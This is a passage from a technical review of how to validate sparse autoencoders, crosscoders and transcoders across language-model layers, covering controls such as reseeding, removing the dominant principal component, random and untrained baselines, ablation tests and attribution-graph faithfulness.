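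The same numbers can describe a false cross-layer latent. If the first coordinate is the whole residual stream at layer 1 and the second is the whole residual stream at layer 2, then one feature exists only at layer 1 and the other only at layer 2, and they occur on different tokens. The stalled latent has equal decoder lengths at both layers, so its layer profile suggests a single feature that persists across both. A second run or an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents might avoid this mistake.

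A high loss is a warning sign, but the theory also shows that a dictionary can reach zero loss without recovering any of the true features. If there are more latents than features, many solutions give perfect reconstruction, and reconstruction error cannot distinguish between them. The paper proposes *feature anchoring*, which ties some latents to known directions during training. This improved feature recovery in its tests, but it requires knowing some correct directions in advance. The theory simplifies real training by leaving out offsets and mostly treating features as if they occurred one at a time.

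### Removing the dominant direction

Many trained models contain a large signal that a dictionary can reconstruct perfectly in many ways. PC1 accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the language models that Delisle and Tan studied. The cause is *massive activations*, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often including the first token of the text. Early MLPs write these values, and later attention heads use them to direct attention to those tokens.

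Suppose PC1 is the horizontal axis and a token's vector is (10, 0). The table shows three ways to reconstruct it exactly.

| Decoder vectors | Activations | Sum of activations | Reconstruction after removing the first latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 10 | 10 | (0, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) | 6.25 each | 12.5 | (5, −3.75) |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) | 8.33 each | 16.7 | (5, −6.67) |

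The vertical parts of each pair cancel, so the two latents can be at any angle to each other, as long as neither is vertical. In a real model, the part outside PC1 can also point in any of infinitely many directions perpendicular to PC1. TopK with k of at least 2 does not distinguish between these solutions, and different runs end up with different ones. An L1 penalty is lowest for a single latent along PC1, because that solution has the smallest sum of activations.

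These arbitrary latents seem so important because removing one member of a pair leaves a large error outside PC1, where the original vector had nothing (last column). Delisle and Tan tested this in four models by removing only the part of each top latent that lies outside PC1. This alone produced 88% to 100% of the average increase in prediction loss. Each dictionary had 38 to 106 latents that jointly rebuilt PC1, about 1% of those in use. At most 2.6% of these latents reappeared in another run.

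PC1 also makes reconstruction scores look better than they should. If w is its share of the variance, then

total FVU = w × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w) × (FVU outside PC1)

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

FVU outside PC1 ≈ total FVU / (1 − w)

With w = 0.97, the error outside PC1 is about 33 times the reported error. In GPT-2, where w was 0.9685 on the test text, total FVU was 0.0044 and FVU outside PC1 was 0.141, a ratio of 31.7. The approximation held to within 0.2% in every model where Delisle and Tan measured it.

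Their remedy, *bypass*, subtracts each vector's PC1 component before training and adds it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the models where the most important latents had been less reproducible than the rest, this raised the sharing rate for the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Keeping the original dictionary and leaving latents aligned with PC1 out of the ranking worked about as well, with rates of 77.5–96%. In GPT-2, ignoring the first token when ranking latents raised the rate from 5.5% to 70%.

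The same thing happens when a dictionary covers two layers. Delisle and Tan trained TopK crosscoders with 8,192 latents on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B, using three seeds. They ranked the latents by how much removing each one increased reconstruction error. The table gives the results.

| Measure | Standard crosscoder | PC1 removed from both layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing among the top 50 latents | 2.7% | 93.0% |
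| Sharing across the dictionary | 72.7% | 71.8% |
| FVU outside PC1 | 0.350 | 0.274 |

Removing a random direction from each layer left sharing among the top 50 at 3.3%, so the improvement comes from removing PC1 specifically. Removing PC1 also raised sharing from 2.7% to 91.3% in a crosscoder trained on two identical copies of layer 12, which shows that the problem does not come from differences between layers.

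Removing PC1 hardly changed sharing across the whole dictionary, because only a few latents reconstruct it. The removal therefore matters mainly for the highest-ranked latents, and the remaining 28% or so must be unmatched for other reasons.

PC1 could also distort layer profiles. In Pythia-160M, it accounted for 10% of the variance after the first layer, between 87% and 93% from the fourth to the ninth, and 45% after the eleventh. If the direction remains similar across those layers, a latent that helps reconstruct it could seem to represent a feature that appears at layer 4 and fades after layer 9. In three untrained versions of the model, PC1 accounted for only about 4% to 5% of the variance at every layer. Training therefore produced the dominant direction, even though its division into latents is arbitrary.

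How much PC1 matters also depends on preprocessing. For a GPT-2 dictionary from OpenAI, Delisle and Tan found that in the original units, the error outside PC1 was 10.9 times the total, but after normalising each token's vector, it was only 1.03 times the total. Lawson and colleagues also standardised their vectors, which may have protected their multi-layer SAEs. Text length matters too, because massive activations often occur near the start of a passage. On the test text for one released Pythia-160M SAE, PC1's share was 88% with passages of 128 tokens and 33% with passages of 2,049. Researchers therefore have to measure how much PC1 matters on their own data.

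### Changing the sparsity rule

A crosscoder latent is *layer-exclusive* if nearly all of its decoder length is at one layer. The number of these latents depends heavily on the penalty, although they look like features that the model creates or erases between layers. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on the same two layers of Pythia-1.4B, using a single seed and the penalty that sums decoder lengths over the layers. They counted a latent as exclusive if one layer had more than 90% of its summed decoder length.

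| Penalty strength λ | L0 | Exclusive to layer 12 | Exclusive to layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,708 | 7.27% | 20.75% |
| 0.003 | 620 | 0.06% | 7.11% |
| 0.010 | 63 | 0.02% | 1.07% |

A penalty on the joint norm produced no exclusive latents at any of these strengths, and neither did TopK. The model and the text were the same, so the exclusive latents in the table depend on the training objective.

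Suppose a latent's decoder vector has length 1 at layer 16 and a small length r at layer 12. The summed penalty is proportional to 1 + r, while the joint penalty is proportional to √(1 + r²), or about 1 + r²/2. With r = 0.2, the small vector adds 20% to the summed penalty but only 2% to the joint one. When r is near zero, changing it barely affects the joint penalty. Any weak correlation between the latent and layer 12 is then enough to sustain a short decoder vector there, whereas the summed penalty can reduce that vector to zero.

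The summed penalty exaggerates exclusivity, but the joint penalty and TopK can hide it, so the TopK result doesn't rule out the model having features specific to one layer. The highest percentages come from a crosscoder with about a third of its dictionary active on each token, which is hardly sparse. At an L0 of 63, close to what researchers normally use, exclusive latents were rare even with the summed penalty.

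At every strength, more latents were exclusive to layer 16 than to layer 12. This could mean the layers in between add more features than they erase. But Delisle and Tan compared decoder lengths in the original units, and residual stream vectors usually grow with depth, which makes it easier for a latent to count as exclusive to the later layer.

For the similar artefacts in comparisons between two models, Minder and colleagues have a test called *latent scaling*. For a latent that seems to exist only in a chat model, they find the multiple β of its contribution that best fits the chat model's activations, then do the same for the base model. The ratio

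ν = β(base) / β(chat)

is near 0 if the latent is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models contain it equally. When the ratio is high, they repeat the fit on two parts of the base model's activations. If the latent's content is in the reconstruction error, the penalty has shrunk its base decoder vector to zero. If the content is in the reconstruction, other latents already represent it.

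Researchers could also use latent scaling, which looks for a latent's chat-model direction in the base model, to compare two layers. But directions often change with depth, so the test could miss a feature that had only rotated between layers and wrongly confirm that the latent is exclusive to one layer.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found that, in comparisons between models, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. A shared latent can reduce the error in both models, but an exclusive one can reduce it in only one. If the dictionary has too few latents for all the features, an exclusive latent reduces the total error enough to be learned only if it fires often, which it can do by combining several features.

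Artificial data supported this explanation. With 700 true features and 1,024 latents, exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones, but with 450 features and 4,096 latents they did not. In real models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features and reduced the penalty on those latents to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual. The exclusive latents then fired less often and were easier to interpret. If layer-exclusive latents behave the same way, a group of them may contain several unrelated features even when the model has features specific to that layer.

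### Randomising the dictionary

Researchers can also test how much a result depends on the learned directions by replacing them with random ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions in which parts of the dictionary keep random values during training. It covers two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, with three seeds for each version. The ordinary SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, but were significantly better at single-latent probing in only 21 and at editing the model's behaviour in 20.

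The remaining comparisons show that a fairly good probing score is weak evidence that training found the right directions. They do not prove that random dictionaries are equally good, because with three seeds a real difference can easily fail to reach significance. The same control would be useful for a multi-layer SAE. If one with random, fixed decoder vectors gave similar layer profiles, those profiles would not depend on having learned the model's features.

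### Training the dictionary on an untrained model

Changing the seed or the penalty does not change the language model. To test whether a pattern depends on what the model has learned, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained per-layer SAEs on several versions of the same Pythia models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. An embedding is the vector that a model assigns to a token before the first layer.

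| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Fully re-randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
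| Control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Trained |

Most SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens, with an expansion factor of 64 and k = 32. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, then judged which marked tokens in other examples fitted the explanation. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised models was wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues repeated the test on two models using SAEs trained on a billion tokens and got similar results.

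A latent from layer 20 of the fully re-randomised Pythia-6.9B shows how this is possible. It fired on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and "Stark Raving Solutions". The model had learned nothing about them, but every occurrence of the token started from the same embedding, and the random layers preserved enough of it for an SAE to detect. More generally, if sparse features z produce the activation x = Dz, multiplying x by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, so the same sparse features produce the new activation, but with different directions.

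Trained and randomised models did differ in how their latents changed with depth. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of the tokens on which each latent fired, which is low for a latent tied to one token and high for one that responds to many. In trained models, average entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. For research on several layers, this suggests comparing trained and untrained models on how their latents change across all the layers, instead of on average interpretability scores.

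Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. They note that SAEs in Karvonen and colleagues' work on chess extracted considerably more structure from trained models than from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues later found a measure that distinguishes trained from random models for language. When they repeated their seed test on an untrained GPT-2, most stable latents disappeared and unstable ones dominated, even though many latents still received high interpretability scores. Activations from a trained model therefore constrain the dictionary much more strongly than those from an untrained one, at least in GPT-2.

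PC1 makes it harder to compare reconstruction error between trained and untrained models. In the middle of Pythia-160M, PC1 accounts for about 92% of the variance, so total FVU understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of about 12. In an untrained version, PC1 accounts for only 4% or 5%, and the factor is about 1.05. The trained model could therefore have a much larger error outside PC1 even when the total scores are equal, so it is better to compare that error.

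*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns such comparisons into a formal test. Researchers apply the same method to B randomised models and count how many give a result at least as strong as the real one. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised models with an equal or stronger result) / (1 + B)

With three randomised models, the p-value cannot fall below 0.25, however large the difference. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 randomised models. That requires a lot of compute if each one needs its own dictionary, but it is feasible for a small model.

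The paper also lists less drastic ways to randomise a model, two of which suit work on several layers. One is to reinitialise only some of the layers. A pattern that depends on what layers 7 to 12 have learned should change when those layers are random, even if the first six remain intact. The other is to rotate the activations at random. If each layer gets a different rotation, features no longer keep the same direction across layers, so any persistence that remains in a multi-layer SAE must come from chance overlap. This test is useless for a standard crosscoder, which can rotate its encoder and decoder weights at each layer to match and reach exactly the same loss.

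### How much persistence copying alone would produce

Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, even an untrained model should show persistence across layers. Suppose a token's embedding has length 1, and each layer adds a vector of length s at right angles to everything before it. This is a reasonable approximation for random vectors in a space with many dimensions. The cosine similarity between the vectors after layers m and n, with m smaller than n, is

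√((1 + ms²) / (1 + ns²))

With s = 0.5, the similarity is 0.95 between layers 6 and 7 and 0.56 between layers 1 and 12. A multi-layer SAE latent aligned with the embedding could fire at every layer. If the vectors are normalised, its activation would fall from 0.89 after layer 1 to 0.5 after layer 12, even though no layer has removed the embedding.

Copying can also produce feature drift in a crosscoder. If a random layer's output depends mostly on the token, the layer adds nearly the same vector whenever that token occurs. One crosscoder latent can then reconstruct the embedding and all these additions. Its decoder direction would change gradually, again with a similarity of 0.56 between layers 1 and 12. A model that has learned nothing could therefore show, to some extent, the drift that Lindsey and colleagues found, the gradual fading of their latents, and the advantage of one crosscoder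 over separate SAEs with the same total number of latents.

The size of the effect depends on s. With s = 0.1, the similarity between layers 1 and 12 would be 0.95 instead of 0.56. An untrained model and a re-randomised one can have very different weight sizes, so a study of persistence should include both. Another version that kept the trained embeddings would show how much of a group of related words was present before the first layer.

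No published study appears to have trained a multi-layer SAE, or a crosscoder that covers several layers, on an untrained language model. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) comes fairly close, but its crosscoders compare the same layer at different stages of training, such as after 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. They can show which features training adds or removes, but not how an untrained model's features are spread across its layers.

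The missing experiment would be especially informative for multi-layer SAEs. Copying should keep latents active over many layers, but Lawson and colleagues found that they were active over only a narrow range on single tokens. If the range were equally narrow in an untrained Pythia model, competition for the k places would be a likely cause. If latents in the untrained model stayed active over many more layers, that would be good evidence that training makes the content of the residual stream change from layer to layer. Groups need the same comparison, because words that occur together could produce them even in an untrained model.

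### The controls in order

| Control | What to compare | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain with new seeds | Latents, layer profiles and the directions that each group covers | An accident of the random start | Biases common to every run |
| Remove PC1 at each layer | The highest-ranked latents and the error outside PC1 | Arbitrary ways of rebuilding PC1 | Arbitrary divisions of other features |
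| Change the sparsity rule | Layer profiles and the number of layer-exclusive latents | A pattern that only one penalty produces | Biases common to all the rules |
| Fix the dictionary's directions at random | Layer profiles and probing scores | Results that do not require learned directions | Whether the learned directions are the model's own |
| Rotate each layer differently | Persistence in a multi-layer SAE | Chance overlap between directions | Whether a common direction keeps its meaning |
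| Reinitialise some of the layers | Layer profiles before and after the random layers | A pattern that does not depend on what those layers learned | Which learned computation matters |
| Use untrained and re-randomised models | Persistence, drift and groups | Copying and word statistics as the whole explanation | Whether the model uses what it has learned |

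## Testing whether the model uses the features and groups

A group of latents could reappear with every random seed, remain after PC1 is removed and be absent from untrained models, yet play no part in the model's predictions. The earlier controls help show where a pattern comes from, but to find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and measure the effect, or study the computation that turns one layer's activations into the next layer's.

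### Features of the activations and features of the model

Some interpretability researchers distinguish *features of the activations*, which help describe how the vectors at a layer vary, from *features of the model*, which are the quantities the model's computations depend on. They argue that methods which look only at activations tend to find features of the activations.

Activations contain patterns from the data that the model may never use. Suppose a model represents a city's distance from the equator and its average temperature as two separate numbers, uses them for different purposes and never compares them. Cities far from the equator are colder, so the activations lie near a curve, and an SAE may learn latents for different parts of that curve. The curve might be absent in an untrained model, because only training makes the two numbers readable from the activations. The latents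 would then pass the untrained-model test even though no part of the model uses the relationship between distance and temperature.

Even if the model uses a curve, it may divide the curve differently from the SAE. An SAE might cover the curve with 500 latents while later layers read only 100 directions, closely spaced where precision helps the prediction and far apart elsewhere. We can't tell from the activations alone where precision improves the prediction.

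Sparsity can also favour combinations over their parts. Suppose a model represents red and blue squares and circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. Each property has its own direction of length 1, at right angles to the others. A dictionary of colours and shapes needs two active latents for a red square, with a total activation of 2. A dictionary of combinations needs one, with an activation of √2 (about 1.41). Both L0 and an L1 penalty therefore favour the combinations. However, 100 colours and 100 shapes form 10,000 combinations, so a small dictionary would do better to learn the 200 separate properties.

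Finally, an SAE can learn by-products of a computation. For example, an MLP might use ten neurons to approximate x² and pass on only one weighted sum of their activations. The activations also vary in other directions, so an SAE trained on them may find interpretable latents that no later layer can read. This is mainly a problem for dictionaries trained on neurons, because the residual stream receives only the weighted sum.

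Defenders of dictionary methods reply that it is useful to know which concepts a model represents, even if the SAE divides them differently from the model. One can still work out the effect of "red" from the effects of "red square" and "red circle". But the same defence applies to individual neurons, which describe a layer without any error. The dictionary was supposed to do the work of finding the model's features from how later layers use them. Another reply is that interventions can show which latents matter. These help, but a direction that is only close to one the model uses would also pass such a test. The argument shows that a dictionary can mislead, but not how often real dictionaries do.

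Pooling layers only partly answers these objections. They all still apply to a multi-layer SAE, because it encodes every vector separately. A crosscoder reads several layers of a token together, but if the layers in between only rotate the two numbers for distance and temperature, the curve is present at every layer. The crosscoder can then learn latents for stretches of the curve, with long decoder vectors at every layer. "Red square" also remains the sparser description at every layer. The crosscoder receives the results of each layer's computation, but no information about which directions the layer read.

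### When circuits read the same vector differently

Even if we knew all of those directions, they might not give us one correct dictionary. In *The features a model thinks in*, Lucius Bushnaq imagines a model that represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional part of its activation space. The 50 dimensions correspond to attributes such as size and furriness, and each animal's direction is a combination of them. Some circuits read the animal directions, for instance to recall facts about elephants, while others read the attributes to infer, say, that a furry animal may cause trouble for people with allergies.

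A version with two attributes shows the difficulty. Let the direction for "bear" be (0.8, 0.6), where the first coordinate is size and the second is furriness. When the text mentions a bear, the activation is (0.8, 0.6). A circuit that reads the bear direction gets 1, one that reads size gets 0.8, and one that reads furriness gets 0.6. But a dictionary whose three latents had these activations would return

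1 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1) = (1.6, 1.2)

which is twice the real vector. The dictionary can correct this by halving every activation, but then no latent equals the quantity that a circuit reads. The size circuit would seem to receive 0.4 from the size latent and another 0.4 from the bear latent.

A dictionary of animals alone makes the animal circuits simple, but can connect the size circuit to 1,000 latents. A dictionary of attributes alone makes the size circuit simple, but gives each animal circuit about 50 connections.

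Several commenters objected that the attributes are the real units, because an animal has no direction independent of them. Bushnaq replied that individual neurons are basic units in the same sense, and that a diagram made only of such units would hide the circuits that respond to particular animals. Another commenter imagined training the model further to represent each animal's Scrabble score. New circuits might then read an elephant direction that includes the score, while old circuits still read the original direction. Bushnaq agreed that an interpretability tool should distinguish the two directions, but thought the same situation could arise in a model without this geometry.

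The example is hypothetical, and Bushnaq's view that such cases are common is a guess. If they are common, pooled dictionaries are especially likely to have this problem, because layer 5 might use animal features while layer 12 uses attribute features from nearly the same vector. A causal test can therefore show that some computation depends on a latent, but not that the latent belongs to the only correct dictionary.

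### Removing one latent

The simplest causal test is *ablation*. Researchers subtract a latent's contribution at one layer, run the later layers on the result and measure how the output changes:

x′ = x − zᵢdᵢ

This leaves the dictionary's reconstruction error in place. Researchers can instead replace x with a reconstruction that omits the latent. They then have to compare the output with that of the full reconstruction, because a comparison with the unmodified model would count the reconstruction error as an effect of the latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the full reconstruction as its baseline.

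Removing any vector can disturb a model, so the test also needs a control. Cho and colleagues studied latents in Gemma 2 2B that respond to a single token. They compared each latent with random latents of matched strength at the same positions. Removing the single-token latents did more damage, even among the quarter with the weakest activations, so strength alone can't explain the difference. The controls had almost no effect, but the test measured the model's score for one token, and there was little reason to expect an arbitrary latent to affect it.

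Delisle and Tan found that removing one of several latents that cancel each other can do great damage, so a large effect doesn't show that a latent stands for a feature. A latent can also have the right direction for a feature but not fire when the feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested dictionaries against features known in advance. In a deliberately poor dictionary, 17 of the 22 latents that best matched a feature never fired when that feature was presented alone. One of these 17 had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with its feature.

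The effect can also depend on the context. Hoang and colleagues removed the same latent in many prompts and compared the changes in the model's logits, its scores for each possible next token. In three kinds of SAE, a latent's effects rarely pointed in a consistent direction. Latents involved in recalling a city's country had more orderly effects than latents involved in copying or applying rules from the prompt. This makes sense, since a latent that helps to copy a word should promote a different word each time. The model could therefore still use a latent whose effects are inconsistent, but testing it on a handful of prompts may reveal little about its effects on others.

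Ablation is harder for a crosscoder latent because it has a decoder vector at every layer. Suppose the latent contributes 3 units along one direction at layers 1, 2 and 3, and the model only copies forward what layer 1 wrote. Subtracting 3 at layer 1 removes the contribution from all three layers. Subtracting 3 again at layer 2 leaves −3, and doing so at layer 3 leaves −6, so the researcher would be testing a strong push in the opposite direction. Removing the contribution only at the first layer avoids this and shows whether the later contributions depended on the first one.

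### Learning only what each layer adds

A separate SAE for each layer causes a related problem when researchers replace several layers at once. Much of a later vector is predictable from an earlier one, so the dictionaries overlap and their errors can interact. The residualised SAEs of Poduval and colleagues are meant to reduce this overlap. The researchers take the linear prediction of each chosen layer from the previous one, with matrix A and offset c, and train the later SAE only on the remainder:

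r = x_later − (A x_earlier + c)

They reconstruct the later vector by applying A and c to the reconstruction of the earlier one, then adding the SAE's reconstruction of r. If a layer only rotates its input, the matrix A can learn the rotation, and the later SAE needs no latents for it.

But "new" here means only that a linear map can't predict it. In the Icelandic example, the later SAE would have no latent for "fishing", even if the model computes fishing as a separate concept.

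Poduval and colleagues tested the method on layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, using 65,536 latents per layer and average values of k from 40 to 320. Residualised SAEs explained 0.780 to 0.864 of the variance of the original activations, less than the 0.823 to 0.902 explained by ordinary SAEs. The residualised SAEs still preserved the model's predictions better when the researchers computed every reconstruction from the intact model's activations. At k = 320, the prediction loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the intact model, so the typical probability of the correct token fell to about 87% of its former value.

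Part of this advantage may come from using more latents. If each replacement overwrites the whole residual stream, the model's output depends only on the reconstruction of layer 18, the last one replaced. An ordinary SAE builds that reconstruction from about k latents, while a residualised SAE also carries forward the reconstructions of the three earlier layers, so it can draw on about 4k latents. Comparing the two with the same total number of latents would show how much of the gain comes from removing predictable content.

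When the replacements ran in sequence, however, so that each one changed the input to the next SAE, ordinary SAEs did better at the lowest values of k and residualised SAEs did better at k = 160 and 320. Poduval and colleagues suggest that with too few latents, the SAE omits part of the remainder and the linear map cannot restore it. On Gemma 2 9B, which they tested only at k = 160, the residualised SAEs did better throughout. Sequential replacement with them raised the loss by 0.743 to 1.093, depending on how far apart the layers were, compared with 1.591 to 2.371 for ordinary SAEs.

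To measure how replacements interact, Poduval and colleagues use a quantity they call *overinteraction*. If Δ(S) is the rise in loss from replacing all the layers in a set S, and Δ(l) is the rise from replacing layer l alone, then

OI(S) = Δ(S) − sum of Δ(l) over the layers in S

Suppose replacing one layer raises the loss by 0.2 and replacing another raises it by 0.3. If replacing both raises the loss by 0.7, the overinteraction is 0.2, and if it raises the loss by 0.4, the overinteraction is −0.1.

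Ordinary SAEs had large negative values on Pythia, especially at low k, while residualised SAEs were much closer to zero from k = 80 upwards. The effect of replacing several layers was therefore easier to predict from single replacements with residualised SAEs. But a negative value isn't a fault in itself, because if two SAEs discard the same information, the second does little further damage and the combined loss is lower than the sum of the separate losses.

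Other tests also gave mixed results. On Pythia, a classifier given five latents identified labelled properties more accurately when the latents were residualised (0.879 against 0.849 at k = 40). Residualised latents did worse in all eight comparisons of a test that removes a misleading association while trying to preserve useful information. The method therefore seems promising for replacing several layers, but less so for removing a particular concept.

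### Replacing the MLPs

Ablation shows that something matters, but not how the model computes it. For that, researchers use *transcoders*, which predict an MLP's output from its input through a sparse list of latents. The cross-layer transcoder, the strictly causal design described earlier, does this for the whole model. With xₗ for the residual stream that layer l's MLP reads, and yₗ for the MLP's output, it computes

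zₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁,ₗz₁ + D₂,ₗz₂ + … + Dₗ,ₗzₗ

where JumpReLU sets scores below a learned threshold to zero, and Dₘ,ₗ holds the decoder vectors with which latents at layer m write to layer l.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained such transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a *replacement model*, which keeps the original attention but replaces every MLP with the transcoder. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, which had ten million latents, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. This test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's errors can also grow as they pass from layer to layer.

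To explain the model's output on one prompt, the researchers add the reconstruction error back at every layer and hold the attention patterns fixed. These adjustments guarantee that the output matches the original model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. They also make each latent's score a sum of contributions from earlier latents, tokens and errors, which the researchers draw as an *attribution graph*.

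Researchers tested the graphs by changing latents in the original model. The graph's estimate of one latent's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first latent. They also made the same changes in the original model and the error-corrected model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the mismatch grew considerably over further layers. The graphs therefore predict effects in nearby layers reasonably well and effects in distant layers much worse.

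Individual cases can still be convincing. Haiku correctly completes "36+59=" with 95, and its graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the latents for a final 6, Haiku answered 98, as though it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. When they suppressed the latents for a final 9, it answered 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. The researchers usually chose the range of layers where a change had the largest effect, so the experiments support the graph's broad outline more than its exact strengths.

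Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out how the model computes them. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" back to a latent marking the correct option, but did not show how the model had identified that option. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases where attention is the important part of the computation.

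According to Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring learned latents, several groups later built their own versions of the method and recovered many of the original findings. These findings are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one implementation, but every version could have the same bias. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders performed similarly in an image model. Replacing only the late MLPs hardly changed the model's accuracy, while replacing the MLPs in all layers at every position reduced it.

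### Shortcuts across layers

Latents that write directly to distant layers make a circuit easier to read, but the circuit can then omit steps that the model takes. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to latents at layer 1. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the two concepts reinforced each other. If the model relies on this interaction, the cross-layer graph, which doesn't show it, describes the wrong causal path.

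*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small network whose workings the researchers set by hand. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second combines them:

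i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any latents at the second layer. It had learned a lookup table in which four first-layer latents, one for each input combination where the answer is yes, wrote the final result directly. But the second layer of the original network needs the first layer's results, and cutting the connection between the two layers makes the network fail.

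The two mechanisms can give different outputs on other inputs, so the difference between them can matter even if the outputs on the original 16 are always right. Some commenters had doubted this. Suppose the lookup table consists of the latent ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) and its three counterparts with other signs. It agrees with the network on all 16 inputs, but for a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the network returns 1 and the table returns 0.

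The sparsity penalty may encourage such shortcuts. Like Ameisen and colleagues' penalty, it depends on the joint norm of a latent's decoder vectors, so extending an active first-layer latent to the next layer increases the penalty less than activating a separate latent there.

Evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents at the first layer as at later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the top prediction came from latents in the first two layers when using a cross-layer transcoder, but from latents at all depths when using per-layer transcoders. Even a faithful cross-layer transcoder should show some concentration, because it is meant to let early latents stand for features that later layers only amplify.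 When a commenter training transcoders for Qwen 3 penalised the sum of decoder lengths instead of their joint norm, the spread of active latents over layers changed little, so the joint norm is probably not the whole explanation.

Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) trained transcoders on a layer that computes the absolute value of each input separately. When one input vector made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a latent for that vector, although the layer did not treat it specially. The vector had three non-zero entries, so the extra latent let the transcoder use one latent for it instead of three.

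As a remedy, Olah suggests comparing the *Jacobians* of the layer and the transcoder, which are tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Penalising the difference between the two Jacobians removed the false latent in this example. Real transcoders may have room to improve on this measure. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that, for the late layers of Gemma 3, the Jacobians of six published transcoders matched the model's less well than those based on plain neurons did, with cosine similarities 0.1 to 0.2 lower.

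### Removing a whole group

To test whether a group of latents matters, researchers can subtract the contributions of all its members at once. For comparison, they can also remove random groups of the same size, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) does. The random groups should also match the original in how often and how strongly their members fire. If 100 of 65,536 latents are active on a token, a random group of nine will include an active one only about once in 70 attempts. Most of the control removals would then change nothing, and almost any active group would seem important.

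Hoang and colleagues ran such a test on three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They used four tasks in which the model has to follow examples or rules in the prompt. For each task, they selected latents that were active on at least 90% of prompts at the final token before the answer, and checked that this held across different versions of the task. They then removed the whole group at that token and compared the result with the effect of removing each of 20 random groups matched for size, frequency and strength. They used only prompts that the intact model answered correctly, so its accuracy was 100%. Each pair in the table gives the accuracy without the selected group, then the average accuracy without a random group.

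| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed an earlier sequence | 95.7% / 98.3% | 65.1% / 95.7% | 64.3% / 95.8% |
| Give the label for a set of words | 76.5% / 93.4% | 18.4% / 93.6% | 19.9% / 94.7% |
| Apply a rule about invented categories | 71.3% / 94.4% | 47.1% / 95.7% | 17.9% / 92.1% |
| Translate a word | 89.9% / 98.7% | 72.9% / 98.2% | 66.0% / 97.5% |

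Accuracy fell more for the selected group than for the random groups in all 12 cases, and was always at least four standard deviations below the random groups' average. This is good evidence that the selected groups contribute to the tasks beyond what their size and activity would explain, but it doesn't show that every member is necessary.

The damage depended heavily on the dictionary. For the copying task, removing five latents lowered accuracy by 4.3 points with the ReLU SAE and by 34.9 with the TopK SAE. The model and the task were the same, so the size of the drop also depends on how much of the relevant activity each dictionary puts into the selected latents. It therefore can't be used alone to measure how important copying is to layer 12.

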